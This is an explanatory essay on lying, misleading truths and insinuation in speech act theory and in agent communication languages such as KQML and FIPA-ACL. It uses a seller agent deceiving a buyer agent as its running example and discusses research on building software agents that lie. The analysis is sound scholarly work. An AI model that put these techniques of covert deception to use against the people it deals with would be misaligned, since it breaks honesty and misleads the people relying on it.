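# Lying, Hinting and Insinuating in Formal Models of Agent Communication

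## Speech acts, sincerity and messages between software agents

A speech act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, promising or warning. Speakers perform most of these acts openly, and can perform many of them just by naming them, as in "I promise to come". A smaller group, including lying and insinuating, fails if the speaker names the act, so nobody can lie by saying "I hereby lie". These are covert speech acts, in which the speaker means to keep at least part of their intention from being openly recognized.

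Philosophers developed the theory of speech acts in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1990s, computer scientists used it to design agent communication languages, which are standard formats for messages between software agents (programs that act with some independence and interact with each other). Each message has a label naming the act that its sender performs, such as inform or request. This format suits acts that the sender performs openly, but it has no obvious way to represent a lie, which has the same label as an honest statement, or a hint, whose point appears nowhere in the message.

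### A car sale

A seller agent, s, is trying to sell a used car to a buyer agent, b. Let p be "this car has never been in an accident" and q "the dealer next door turns back odometers". The seller believes that the car has been in an accident. Consider three things s might say:

- The lie: "It has never been in an accident."
- The misleading truth: "It passed its inspection last month." The car did pass, and s hopes that b will infer p.
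- The insinuation: "If you buy next door, have the mileage checked." The seller wants b to come away believing q, and wants to be able to deny having meant it.

Only the lie contains anything that s believes is false. The insinuation is not a statement, and it need not be dishonest, because s may believe q and still prefer that nobody can quote s as saying it.

### Saying, doing and bringing about

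The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose 1955 Harvard lectures were published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin began with sentences such as "I christen this ship the Joseph Stalin", which seem to do something, while ordinary descriptive sentences only say something. As the linguist Sadock recounts in *Speech Acts*, Austin eventually gave up this contrast because every normal utterance does both. He replaced it with three acts that a speaker typically performs at once.

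When a man says "Shoot her!", his locutionary act is uttering those words with their ordinary meaning, using "her" to refer to a particular woman. His illocutionary act is what he does in saying them, which is to urge, advise or order the hearer to shoot. His perlocutionary act is what he brings about by saying them, which is to persuade the hearer. Below, "speech act" means the illocutionary act. At the car dealer's, s utters a sentence about the car, thereby asserts p, and may convince b of p, though that depends on b.

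Austin distinguished illocutions from perlocutions mainly by testing whether the act could be done with an explicit performative, an utterance that performs an act by naming it. The usual form is "I" followed by a verb in the simple present, optionally with "hereby". For example, one can urge somebody by saying "I urge you to shut the door", but one can never persuade somebody by saying "I persuade you to shut the door" (*Speech Acts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Searle and Vanderveken (1985) explain in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* that illocutionary acts have to do with understanding, so a convention can settle that certain words count as a statement or a promise, but no convention could guarantee that the hearer ends up persuaded, annoyed or amused.

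Naming an act can be enough to perform it because, as Searle and Vanderveken treat it, an explicit performative is a declaration, an act that brings about the state of affairs it represents, as a declaration of war does. The speaker declares that she promises, and if the declaration succeeds, she has promised. The words alone are not enough. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of somebody who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep and has promised nothing.

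This test is rough, as Austin knew. "You are fired" dismisses an employee without "I", while "I bet him every morning that it will rain" fits the formula but only reports a habit. Threats pose a harder problem. Sadock points out that threatening looks like an illocutionary act, yet nobody can threaten a student by saying "I threaten you with a failing grade". So the fact that "I hereby lie" fails does not by itself show that lying is not a speech act.

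### Sincerity

Searle and Vanderveken write a speech act as F(P), a force F applied to a propositional content P. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content but differ in force, since the first is a prediction and the second an order. They divide force into seven components, of which the sincerity condition bears most directly on lying. A speaker who performs a speech act also expresses a state of mind with the same content: a belief for an assertion, an intention for a promise, a desire for a command. Speakers can always express a state of mind they are not in, and they are insincere when they do.

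An insincere promise is still a promise. John Searle's 1969 rules for promising explain why. Under one rule, the speaker should use the words of promising only if she intends to do the thing. Under a separate rule, uttering those words counts as undertaking an obligation to do it. Breaking the first rule leaves the second in force, so someone who promises to meet you for lunch without intending to come has still promised, and you may complain when she stays away. Austin called such cases abuses. He contrasted them with failures in which no act takes place, as when a passer-by smashes a bottle on a ship's prow and "christens" it.

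Searle and Vanderveken use this to distinguish three outcomes: an act may be unsuccessful, successful but defective, or successful and free of defects. A lie can be a successful but defective assertion. The theory allows s to assert p while believing p false.

The speech act is still tied to the state of mind. It is odd to say "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining", although both halves could be true at once (this is Moore's paradox). Searle and Vanderveken attribute the oddness to the speaker expressing a belief while denying that she has it. They add that expressing a belief commits the speaker to having it, whether or not she does. The lying seller therefore lacks the belief expressed but is committed to having it. Much of the later disagreement is over whether a model should build on the missing belief or on the commitment.

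### Meaning more than one says

Searle's account relies heavily on convention, whereas Paul Grice, in articles of 1957 and 1967, emphasised intention. In Sadock's summary, a speaker communicates by making certain intentions evident and getting the audience to recognise them, and to recognise that the speaker wanted this. Suppose someone at a party looks at her watch. If she simply wants to know the time, she does not mean anything by it, but she does if she is letting her partner see her look, to indicate that they should leave.

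Grice also distinguished what a speaker says, which determines whether the remark is true, from implicatures, which are what the speaker communicates beyond that. A conversational implicature depends on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. For example, a man who says "Sir, you are standing on my foot" is probably also asking the other man to move.

The misleading truth works in this way. The buyer b assumes that s is offering something relevant to the car's condition. A passed inspection is relevant if it means that the car is sound, and b supposes that a sound car has probably not been in a crash. Each step relies on s being cooperative, which s is only pretending to be.

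With the insinuation, b has more to work out. In Searle and Vanderveken's terms, the remark is a conditional speech act in which s gives advice on the condition that b buys next door, and asserts nothing about the dealer. The buyer has to ask why anyone would single out that dealer's mileage for a check. Searle and Vanderveken do mention hints and insinuation, alongside metaphor and irony, as ways of performing acts non-literally. Scholars disagree about how far an insinuating speaker wants the hearer to recognise the intention.

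The 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses an example from advertising to discuss whether a speaker who implicates something also asserts it. An advertiser tells you that Miracle Cream reversed hair loss in Bob, Mike and Fred, and hopes you will conclude that it will reverse yours. Whether he has indirectly asserted that conclusion seems to depend on whether you could accuse him of lying if he does not believe it. You could do so only if he intended to commit himself to the claim and his audience could recognize that intention. Hoping that the hearer will draw a conclusion is not enough. The seller's remark about the inspection is a borderline case.

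### Notation and common belief

Three symbols cover most of what the formal models need. Bel_s p means that s believes p. Int_s p means that s intends that p. Say_sb p means that s tells b that p. They can nest: Bel_b Int_s Bel_b p means that b believes that s intends b to believe p. The signs ¬ and ∧ stand for "not" and "and". With r for "the car passed its inspection last month", the three remarks come out like this:

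| Remark | What s says | What s believes | What s intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Say_sb p | Bel_s ¬p | usually Int_s Bel_b p |
| Misleading truth | Say_sb r | Bel_s r ∧ Bel_s ¬p | Int_s Bel_b p |
| Insinuation | advice only, so ¬Say_sb q | Bel_s q or not | Int_s Bel_b q |

The "usually" is there because philosophers disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. Definitions also differ on what the liar must believe. Searle and Vanderveken count a statement as a lie when the speaker does not believe it, which is ¬Bel_s p. The definition used here, shown in the table's belief column, is the stronger Bel_s ¬p, that s believes p is false. A seller who never looked into the car's history and has no opinion either way would be lying only on the first definition.

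Openness needs one more notion, common belief, and a dent in the car's door is enough to explain it. Suppose s knows about the dent, and b spotted it last night while walking past the closed lot. Both believe that the door has a dent, but s does not believe that b believes it. Now suppose instead that s was watching from the office window, unseen. Then s believes that b believes it, but b does not know that s knows this, and can still ask "Any damage?" to see whether s is honest. Finally, suppose that the two of them bend over the dent together, each seeing the other look. Now both believe that there is a dent, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. That is common belief. Writing E p for Bel_s p ∧ Bel_b p, it is the endless conjunction E p ∧ E E p ∧ E E E p ∧ …

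When s makes an ordinary, clearly audible assertion of p to b, it normally becomes common belief that s made the assertion and wants b to accept it. A liar needs this to happen without Bel_s ¬p, the liar's belief that p is false, also becoming common belief.

### One message, field by field

The first widely used agent communication language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. It grew out of a consortium, with funding from the US research agency ARPA, that wanted separately built knowledge-based programs to exchange knowledge. Its designers, Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, describe three layers in *KQML*. One holds the content, in whatever language the programs use, and another holds delivery details such as sender and recipient. The message layer, between these two, supplies "a speech act or performative" for the content. Technical writers still call this label a performative,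 but this report calls it the message type to distinguish it from the explicit performative.

KQML reserved about two dozen message types, among them tell, deny, ask-if and advertise, and a community of agents could add its own if its members agreed on the meaning. The routing software never inspected the content. The types had no formal meaning at first. In the designers' early sketch, tell asserted that a given sentence was in the sender's store of beliefs, so the seller's lie would be a false report about s's own store. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* later tied each reserved type to "cognitive" states of the agents, again starting from speech act theory.

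The other main standard, FIPA-ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva. In its specification of message structure, FIPA (2002) defines thirteen fields. Here is the seller's lie as a FIPA message, with invented values in eight of them:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| message type | inform | Names the act; the only field that every message must have |
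| sender | s | Identifies the agent performing the act; an agent that wishes to stay anonymous may omit it |
| receiver | b | Identifies the intended recipient or recipients |
| content | (never-in-accident car17) | Holds the proposition p |
| language | fipa-sl | Names the formal language of the content |
| ontology | used-cars | Points to the vocabulary that gives the content's symbols their meaning |
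| in-reply-to | question4 | Ties the message to b's earlier question |
| conversation-id | sale203 | Groups the messages of one exchange |

The remaining five fields deal with encoding, protocol and replies. A seller who believed p would send the same message, character for character.

In its companion library of message types, FIPA (2002) cites Searle for the distinction between force and content. It requires the sender of an inform message to believe the content, and calls this kind of requirement a sincerity condition. FIPA also says that its rules on when a message is relevant correspond to Grice's maxims of quantity and relation (roughly, say as much as the exchange needs and keep to the point).

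FIPA's specification also includes something close to Grice's account of meaning. An agent that observes a message should believe that the sender intends the message's effect and intends the observer to believe that the sender intends this. When s sends b an inform message that p, b should therefore believe Int_s Bel_b Int_s Bel_b p. The software needs no inner life for this, since FIPA allows goals and intentions to be explicit data structures in an elaborate agent or implicit in the programming assumptions of a simple Java program.

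A message type works much like an explicit performative. Singh (2018), in *Communication Theory*, recasts "The shipment will arrive on Wednesday" as "I inform you that the shipment will arrive on Wednesday", and holds that every communication can be recast this way. Sending an inform message is then like saying "I hereby inform you". None of the 22 message types in FIPA's library is lie, mislead, hint or insinuate.

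Agents built on large language models often omit the label. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares a buyer agent that sends a shop agent a formal request for a price with one that writes "Find out how much item 66A costs!" The agent receiving the second message has to infer from the wording that it is a request. Agents of this kind can exchange all three of the seller's remarks in English, unchanged, and b must work out from the words and the situation what s is trying to do.

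Whether or not the message carries a label, it leaves out the part of the act that s wants to hide. A modeller has to decide where in a formal model that part belongs. It could be treated as a violation of the rules for sending inform, a hidden state of the seller's mind, an effect on b's beliefs, a commitment that s breaks, or the strategy behind a move in a game.

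## Why nobody can lie or insinuate by announcing it

Lying and insinuating each have a hidden part, and wherever a modeller puts it, a speaker cannot do either by openly saying that they are doing so. Suppose the seller, instead of advising b to have the mileage checked, says "I insinuate that the dealer next door turns back odometers." This is an open accusation that leaves s nothing to deny, so s has not insinuated anything. The philosopher Zeno Vendler called this kind of failure "illocutionary suicide", because using the verb that names the act prevents the act.

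"I persuade you to buy this car" fails too, but only because the words can't guarantee the effect. The hearer, b, may still come round a minute later. Saying "I insinuate", however, makes the insinuation less likely to work than if the seller had left the verb out. Searle and Vanderveken call hinting, insinuating and boasting "intrinsically concealed" acts. They treat this as a matter of degree, so the more explicit a speaker makes the intention, the less the remark counts as hinting.

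### Why "I order you to leave" works

Explaining why "I lie" fails requires an account of why "I order" succeeds, and philosophers disagree about that. Austin thought that explicit performatives are neither true nor false. Searle and Vanderveken, as described above, treat them as declarations. Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), argue that they are ordinary statements, and that the hearer infers the order from the statement.

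Suppose someone says to you, "I order you to leave." On Bach and Harnish's account, you take this as a statement that the speaker is ordering you to leave. If the statement is true, he must be giving an order, and since he has not pointed at the door or said anything else, the order can only be the utterance itself. You presume that he is telling the truth, so you conclude that in stating that he is ordering you to leave, he is doing so. Hearers don't consciously go through these steps, because the practice is so familiar that they skip to the conclusion. But Bach and Harnish think the performative would still fail if something blocked one of the steps.

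Searle objected in 1989 that no account of this type could work. As Cohen and Levesque summarise his argument in *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory* (1990), an assertion commits the speaker to the truth of what she asserts. If "I order you to leave" is an assertion, it commits her to having the intention to order. But she can be committed to having an intention she lacks, and nobody gives an order without intending to. Bach and Harnish replied in *How performatives really work* (1992) that performatives need no special explanation, since they succeed in essentially the same way as standard indirect speech acts.

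Austin's position still has defenders, including Reimer (1995), in *Performative utterances*, and Tsohatzidis (2018), in *Performativity and the "True/False Fetish"*. Tsohatzidis points out that if John says "I deny that arithmetic is complete", he has denied it, whereas if Maria tells him "You deny that arithmetic is complete", nobody has denied anything. Yet on the usual view of "I" and "you", the two sentences are true in the same circumstances. So he argues that a performative can't work by having a truth condition that uttering it satisfies. Bach and Harnish can apparently answer that on their account the hearer is looking for something the speaker is doing, and Maria's utterance is not an act of John's.

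The dispute makes little difference to lying, because everyone accepts that "I lie" fails and they disagree only about how to derive it. Suppose s says "I lie to you that this car has never been in an accident", and b reasons as Bach and Harnish describe. Once b takes s to be stating that s is lying, b also takes s to believe that the car has been in an accident. That makes the utterance a poor candidate for the lie, and b has no other candidate. On Searle and Vanderveken's account, s would have to express the belief that p while declaring that s disbelieves p, which is Moore's paradox again. An Austinian can say that the announcement undoes the act whether or not it is true.

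### Speech acts as attempts

Cohen and Levesque, two computer scientists, give the most explicit derivation. They work in a logic of belief, goals, action and time, and define every speech act as an attempt. They treat a performative as an ordinary declarative sentence and derive both an assertion and the act the sentence names from the same utterance, without deriving either from the other.

Their definitions need three more pieces of notation. Goal_s p means that s has chosen p from among the outcomes compatible with s's beliefs. This is weaker than Int_s p, which adds commitment: s will not drop p until s believes that it has come about, that it never will, or that the reason for wanting it has gone. Know_b p means that p is true and b believes it. Finally, C_b p means that b takes p to be common belief between b and s:

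C_b p = Bel_b p ∧ Bel_b Bel_s p ∧ Bel_b Bel_s Bel_b p ∧ …

This is one-sided. Everything in it is in b's head, and b may be wrong, which is what a liar relies on.

An attempt has an ultimate goal, g, and a minimum, m, which is what it takes to make an honest effort. An agent s attempts g by doing e when, just before doing e,

Bel_s (¬m ∧ ¬g) ∧ Goal_s g ∧ Int_s (e brings about m).

So s believes that neither m nor g holds yet, wants g to come about eventually, and intends e to produce at least m. The attempt may fail to achieve g and still be an attempt. Different choices of m and g give different speech acts:

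| Act | Minimum m | Goal g |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting that b do something | b takes it to be common belief that s wants it done, and wants b to intend to do it because s wants it and b is disposed to help | b does it |
| Asserting p | C_b Goal_s Know_b Bel_s p | C_b Bel_s p |

The second row is easier to read from the inside out. When s asserts that the car has never been in an accident, s intends at least for it to be open between them that s wants b to know that s believes this. Ideally, s would achieve slightly more, and it would be open between them that s does believe it. (All these beliefs and goals concern the moment before s spoke.) Asserting p doesn't require the goal of getting b to believe p, which Cohen and Levesque reserve for a separate act, informing, where the goal is Know_b p.

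A lie is then an assertion of p made when Bel_s ¬p. The seller usually also intends b to believe p about the car, Int_s Bel_b p, but the definition doesn't require this. Every lie in this theory is still an attempt to deceive the hearer about what the speaker believes, because of how assertion is defined. When s believes ¬p and asserts p, s is trying to get b to think that s and b openly share the belief that s believes p, which s knows is untrue.

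### From a sentence to the speaker's belief

To connect words to states of mind, Cohen and Levesque use a default rule, which applies unless the observer has information to the contrary. Suppose s has just uttered a declarative sentence L to b. Roughly, b concludes that s believed L and wanted b to know that s believed it, unless b believes that s did not want b to know this.

The rule applies separately at each level of belief about belief. Suppose b has seen a repair bill for the car and thinks that s is lying about the accident. The rule then fails at the lowest level, because b does not think that s believes p. But b may also think that s expects to be believed. If so, b still believes that s believes that b believes that s believes p, and the two can keep discussing the car even though b does not intend to buy it. If b has no contrary belief at any level, the conclusion holds at every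 level, and b has the C_b that an assertion is meant to produce.

The rule refers to what b comes to know after the utterance so that it can handle performatives. Before saying "I request you to pay a deposit", s has not yet requested anything, and s knows it. If the rule depended only on what s believed or wanted to be true beforehand, every performative would fail.

This lets Cohen and Levesque prove (their Theorem 1) that a sincere "I request you to…" is a request. The sentence is true if, in uttering it, s is requesting. Sincerity means that s wants b to know that s believes the sentence, so s believes that s has just made a request. By definition, this means s believes that s had certain beliefs, goals and intentions just before speaking. In this logic agents cannot be wrong about their own beliefs, goals and immediate intentions, and they remember what they believed. So s did have them,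 and anyone who acts with them has made a request.

This is also Cohen and Levesque's answer to Searle. Being committed to having an intention doesn't guarantee having it, but believing that one has it does, if agents have perfect access to their own minds. That is a strong assumption about people, who sometimes misjudge their own intentions, but a weaker one about a program that stores its goals in a list it can read. They prove separately that the performative is also an assertion. This is the harder result, and it needs the extra condition that s expected b to have no suspicion, at any level, about whether s wanted b to know that s believed the sentence.

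The theory handles insincere requests badly. An insincere promise is still a promise, and the same seems true of requests. Suppose s says "I request you to have the car inspected" while hoping that b won't bother. Under the definition above, s has made no request, because s lacks the goal g. But b could fairly say later, "You asked me to have it inspected." The definition of assertion avoids this problem, since s can want b to think that s believes p even when s doesn't believe p. If Cohen and Levesque had required the speaker to believe p, no assertion in their theory could be a lie.

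### The proof, in two cases

Theorem 3 concerns lying. Let L now be the sentence "I lie to you that this car has never been in an accident". If "lie" worked like "request", L would be true exactly when s, in uttering it, lies to b that p. Cohen and Levesque assume both parties know that s has uttered L, and consider whether b has the kind of suspicion that stops the default rule.

Suppose b does not believe that s wanted to hide s's view of L from b. Then the rule applies, and b takes s at face value, concluding that s believes L and wants b to know it. Believing L means believing that one is lying, and s can't be wrong about that, so b can infer that s is lying. This means that s believes the car has been in an accident and is trying to get b to think it is common belief that s believes it hasn't. Nobody trying to do that wants b to know that they believe they are lying, so b concludes that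 s did not want b to know that s believed L. But we supposed that b had no such belief, so this case is impossible.

In the other case, b does have the suspicion, so the default rule doesn't apply and b does not conclude that s wants b to know what s believes. An assertion requires at least that b take it as common belief that s wants b to know that s believes p, and the seller's words give b no reason to think so. The intention behind an assertion therefore can't succeed, so s makes no assertion. Since a lie is a kind of assertion, s doesn't lie either. If b thinks that s speaks competent English, b will look for another reading, perhaps that s is joking or is confessing that the earlier remark about the accident was a lie.

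The published proof is a sketch, and the second case has gaps. The suspicion is about L, whereas the minimum for asserting is about p, so the proof also needs the assumption that nothing else in the situation leads b to think that s wants to come across as believing p. A more interesting gap is the step from "this intention cannot succeed" to "s did not assert anything", because assertions are attempts and people often attempt impossible things. To close this gap, the proof must assume that s foresees how b will reason, since agents in this logic choose only among outcomes they believe possible. A seller who expected b to be too distracted to notice the words "I lie to you that" could still have been trying to pass off p, and on these definitions would have lied. The theorem is therefore safest for speakers who know what effect their words will have, a reasonable idealisation that the rest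 of the theory already makes.

### Extending the result to hints and insinuations

Cohen and Levesque present this as a general model for verbs that name covert acts. They list "hint" and "insinuate" next to "lie" but don't define either. The proof for lying can't be reused unchanged, because it derives the speaker's wish to hide something from the fact that the speaker asserts q while disbelieving it. Insinuating q involves no assertion of q and doesn't require disbelief, so a definition of insinuation would have to include the wish to hide something explicitly.

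The first half of the proof requires that if s is insinuating q, then s does not want b to know that s believes s is insinuating q. Given this condition, b cannot take "I insinuate that the dealer next door turns back odometers" at face value, for the same reason as before. Philosophers disagree over how strong the condition should be. According to *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, Strawson held that the speaker wants the intention to be suspected but not recognised, while Bach and Harnish held that the speaker wants it to stay unrecognised.

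This clause may not be enough, however strong it is. In the second case, b suspects that s was concealing something, which ruins a lie. But on Strawson's view, an insinuating seller wants the buyer to be suspicious, so nothing yet shows that the act has failed. The definition needs another clause requiring that the words have some other reading, on which s did not mean q, and that s intend to be able to fall back on it. "Have the mileage checked" has such a reading, since it's sensible advice about any used car. But "I insinuate that the dealer next door turns back odometers" has no such reading for s to fall back on.

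But once this clause is in the definition, it explains nearly all of why an announced insinuation fails. We can see the failure from the sentence itself, without reasoning about what b believes about s's beliefs. So treating Theorem 3 as the general explanation seems misleading to me.

Hinting is different because people often announce hints. When a quizmaster says "Here's a hint: it's on the Seine", the announcement helps contestants by letting them know that there is something to work out. But the quizmaster can't hint by saying "I hint that the answer is Paris", because that gives the answer. A definition of hinting must require that the words leave q for the hearer to infer, but it need not require that s hide any intention. So only some hints are covert speech acts, and "hint" belongs on Cohen and Levesque's list only when it is followed by a that-clause stating what the speaker hinted.

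### Lies that fool nobody

Cohen and Levesque's definition of lying also has trouble with bald-faced lies, which a speaker tells when both sides know the truth. Suppose s and b have just watched each other read the repair bill. Then s says, "It has never been in an accident." Perhaps a manager is recording the conversation and s wants the recording to sound right.

The first part of the definition holds, since s believes that the car has been in an accident, but s has not asserted p and so has not lied. To assert p, s must have the goal that b take it to be common belief that s believes p. But s knows that this won't happen, and agents in this logic can't choose what they believe won't happen. Even the minimum can't be achieved, because b would have to think that s wanted b to know that s believed p, and it is obvious to both of them that s doesn't believe p.

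People who think that lying requires an intention to deceive may accept the verdict that s did not lie. The reason for it, that s asserted nothing, is harder to accept, because there is a recording of s stating that the car has never been in an accident, and b could play it in court. On Searle and Vanderveken's account, expressing a belief commits the speaker to having it, whether or not anyone believes the speaker, so s lied by asserting p without believing it. To count bald-faced lies as lies, we have to replace Cohen and Levesque's definition of assertion. Changing only the definition of lying won't help.

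Bald-faced lies also show that the need for concealment can't fully explain why announcing a lie fails. Suppose s says, with the bill still on the desk, "I hereby lie to you that this car has never been in an accident." This still isn't a lie that the car has never been in an accident, even though s has nothing to conceal and b already knows the truth. A better candidate is that s would have to go on record as believing p, but the same words also put s on record as believing ¬p. A bald-faced liar who leaves out "I hereby lie" goes on record only as believing p, whatever the buyer privately knows.

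That explanation covers both ordinary and bald-faced lies, but not insinuations, because an insinuating speaker never goes on record about q. The announced lie and the announced insinuation may have in common only that the speaker says something the act requires them to leave unsaid. This is the speaker's disbelief in the case of a lie and the message in the case of an insinuation.

### A message type for lying

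Anyone who tries to write software that lies meets the same problem. Sklar, Parsons and Davies (2004), in *When is it okay to lie?*, started from a system in which agents argue by exchanging messages such as assert(p), question(p) and challenge(p). Its rules let an agent assert only what it could support from its own beliefs or from what the other agent had already said. The researchers wanted to relax this restriction, mostly for benign reasons. For example, a teacher may present a wrong solution so that a pupil will object and explain the right one, and a bidder at an art auction hides how much he would pay.

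The obvious way to represent lying is to add a message type lie(p). Sklar and colleagues reject this because the type is part of the message in their framework, so an agent that sends lie(p) reveals that it is lying. That would defeat both a fraud and the teacher's exercise, since pupils learn little from objecting to a solution labelled "wrong".

Suppose the FIPA message from the car sale has lie in the field that held inform, and all agents know the rule that s may send lie(p) only if Bel_s ¬p. If s follows the rule, b can infer from the label that s believes the car has been in an accident. Since s is in a position to know, b will probably believe it too, just as if s had honestly sent inform(¬p). If s breaks the rule and sends lie(p) while believing p, b ends up wrongly thinking that the car has been in an accident. So an agent could deceive others with the type lie, but only by misusing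 it. If agents attach no rule to the type, b learns nothing from it.

This argument requires much weaker assumptions than Theorem 3, and none about introspection or nested beliefs. The receiver only has to be able to read the type and know what it means, which any useful agent communication language makes possible. A community of KQML agents could agree to add the type, but then receivers would know what it means and would not be deceived. Two conspirators could use a private label, so that s marks a message as a lie when sending it to an accomplice who will pass it on to b. But s is deceiving b, not the accomplice who can read the label, and the version that reaches b should not include it.

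Insinuation also fails when announced. If s labelled the advice to have the mileage checked as `insinuate`, the label would remove the innocent reading that s was counting on. A `hint` label would work, as long as the content field held the clue and not the answer.

In English, the seller can lie without saying "I lie to you that". FIPA's format requires a label on every message, so an agent that wants to lie has to choose one. The useful choice is the label an honest agent would have used, which for a lie about the car is "inform".

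Lying can be treated formally. Cohen and Levesque had to define it in order to prove anything about it, and though their definition may be too narrow, their logic can express it. The problem arises only when speakers apply the word to what they are doing in that very utterance. "I lied to you about the accident" works as a confession, and "The seller is lying to you" works as a warning. A buyer's agent could also keep a log of the messages it received and mark some of them as lies. A language for describing messages can therefore include a term for lying, even though lying can't be a message type in the language used to send them. Sklar and colleagues do something close to this. Their agents lie with the ordinary type assert, but under different conditions for its use, which are private to the sender.

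## The view that only sincere messages belong in an agent language

Unlike Sklar and colleagues, FIPA defined inform so that only a sender who believes the content can perform it. An agent language then doesn't need to represent lying, because anyone who sends an insincere inform is misusing the language, just as someone who moves a rook diagonally is breaking the rules of chess.

### How FIPA defines inform

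For each message type, FIPA gives feasibility preconditions, which must hold for the sender to be able to perform the act, and a rational effect, which is what a sender can hope to achieve by it and so the reason for choosing it. For "s informs b that p" they are:

- Preconditions: Bel_s p ∧ ¬Bel_s (Bel_b p ∨ Bel_b ¬p ∨ Unc_b p ∨ Unc_b ¬p)
- Rational effect: Bel_b p

The new operator, Unc_b p, means that b is unsure about p but thinks it more likely than ¬p. FIPA writes B for Bel and U for Unc, and shortens the bracket to Bif_b p ∨ Uif_b p. Bif_b p means that b either believes p or believes ¬p, and Uif_b p means that b is unsure but thinks one of the two more likely. As in Cohen and Levesque's logic, agents are never wrong about their own attitudes. Their other beliefs can be false, but no agent believes both p and ¬p.

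Bel_s p is the sincerity condition. The rest concerns relevance and requires that s not believe b already has a view on p. A seller with no idea what b thinks satisfies this condition. If s believes that b leans towards p, s should send confirm instead. If s believes that b accepts or leans towards ¬p, s should send disconfirm with the content ¬p. FIPA chose the conditions so that no two of these message types fit the same situation.

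These preconditions are a working simplification. In the full theoretical version, s must also not believe that b believes that s doesn't believe p, and so on through higher levels. Oddly, this means that an honest seller who thinks b has already decided s is lying about the accident could not inform b that the car has never been in one, even if it were true.

Under FIPA, the receiver b should believe that s intends the message's effect. An agent that observes an act is also entitled to believe that the act's preconditions hold, provided they are of a kind that persists after the act. For inform, this gives Bel_b Bel_s p but not Bel_b p, which FIPA leaves to b's trust in the seller's sincerity and reliability. The mention of sincerity is surprising, because if b is already entitled to believe Bel_s p, only the seller's reliability should be in doubt.

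Suppose the buyer b has asked whether the car has been in an accident and has no view either way. An honest seller s believes p, so the preconditions hold and s sends inform with content p. The buyer concludes Bel_s p. If b also thinks that s would know, written Bel_b (Bel_s p → p), then Bel_b p follows and the message has had its rational effect.

### What designers gain

Designers can reason the same way before any agent sends a message. FIPA treats a yes-or-no question as a request that the other agent either inform that p or inform that ¬p. Since agents can inform only of what they believe, the seller's beliefs determine which. If s has no view, or doesn't want b to know it, s sends refuse. So a designer can prove that, as long as messages arrive and b trusts the seller's knowledge of the car, every exchange that ends in an inform leaves b with the same belief about the accident as s.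 Without the sincerity condition the proof fails, because s could answer p while believing either p or ¬p.

The definition also helps senders to plan. An agent that intends b to believe something looks for an act with that rational effect, and FIPA's rules make it intend to perform such an act unless it has a reason not to. If the act's preconditions don't hold, the agent must intend to make them hold. Suppose s wants b to believe that the car has new tyres, but knows that it doesn't. Under these rules, the sensible plan is for s to fit new tyres and then tell b that the car has them.

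Smith, Cohen and colleagues (1998), in *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, applied a similar semantics to KAoS, an agent framework with ready-made conversation policies (patterns for which messages may follow which). They derived the meaning of a whole policy from the meanings of its messages, then used the results to suggest corrections and to show how designers could combine policies into complete dialogues. This is probably the best argument for the view, since designers can't do this with labels that have only an informal meaning.

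Without precise definitions, it can be hard to tell which act a label names. Cohen and Levesque criticised KQML's message types on these grounds in 1995, as Traum reports in *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents*. They found some types vague and others misidentified, arguing that achieve and broker should have been requests. They also found types missing, especially for commissives, which are acts such as promising that commit the speaker to doing something. The complaint about achieve is understandable, because KQML's own description, in *Basic informative performatives*, calls achieve messages requests that the recipient try to make the content true. A program built to reason about requests could not identify an achieve message as a request from its label alone.

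FIPA largely avoids the problem with achieve by deriving its other types from four primitives: inform, request, confirm and disconfirm. It handles commissives less well, because agreeing to do something in FIPA amounts to informing the other agent that one intends to do it. If s agrees to hold the car until Friday without intending to, s has misused inform but hasn't broken an obligation to b, since the definition doesn't include one. Traum thinks logics of belief, goals and intention can't model commissives adequately because a commissive is mainly a commitment to another party.

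### The lie and the hint under this definition

Suppose s believes that the car has been in an accident (Bel_s ¬p). Since beliefs are consistent, Bel_s p is false and the sincerity condition fails. The seller knows this and can't make the condition hold, because s can't change the car's history. A seller who follows the definition can only admit the accident or refuse to answer.

The seller can still send the message. But FIPA's rule about preconditions applies to every agent, so every agent believes that if s has informed b that p, then s believes p. The lying seller knows that it does not believe p, so it must conclude that it has not informed b that p. A buyer who recognises the lie must conclude the same. So only the agents fooled by the lie think an inform took place. Searle and Vanderveken could call the lie a successful but defective assertion, but FIPA's logic has no category for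 it.

FIPA treats an insincere act as something other than the act it resembles. Cohen and Levesque (1988), in *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, similarly distinguish insincere imperatives from true requests. In a footnote to its definition of confirm, FIPA acknowledges that agents may have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but puts such cases outside the scope of the specification.

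The sincerity condition requires the sender to believe the message, whether or not it is true. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) uses an example based on Sartre's story *The Wall*. Interrogators ask Pablo, a prisoner, where his comrade is hiding, and he names the cemetery. He believes the comrade is at his family's house, but the comrade happens to be at the cemetery. Under FIPA's definition, Pablo has misused inform despite saying something true. To represent him, Icard and colleagues keep FIPA's label but relax the sincerity condition, and separately compare what he says with what he believes.

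The misleading truth, however, satisfies FIPA's definition. The seller believes r, that the car passed its inspection last month, and doesn't think b has a view on it, so s can send inform with the content r. The buyer correctly concludes Bel_s r and Int_s Bel_b r. But the seller also intends b to believe p, and this intention, Int_s Bel_b p, is neither in the message nor in anything FIPA entitles b to infer from it.

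The insinuation is harder to fit in. FIPA has no message type for advice, so the closest option for s is to request that b have the mileage checked. The rational effect of a request is that the receiver performs the action, and FIPA requires the sender to intend this effect. An insinuating seller may not care whether b checks the mileage, as long as b comes to distrust the dealer next door. In that case the request is a misuse too, but it is in order if s does want b to check. Either way, the message doesn't contain q, the claim about the odometers. b can't infer q from FIPA's relevance conditions either, although FIPA compares them to Grice's maxims. From the condition for requests, b learns only that s thinks b wasn't already set on having the mileage checked.

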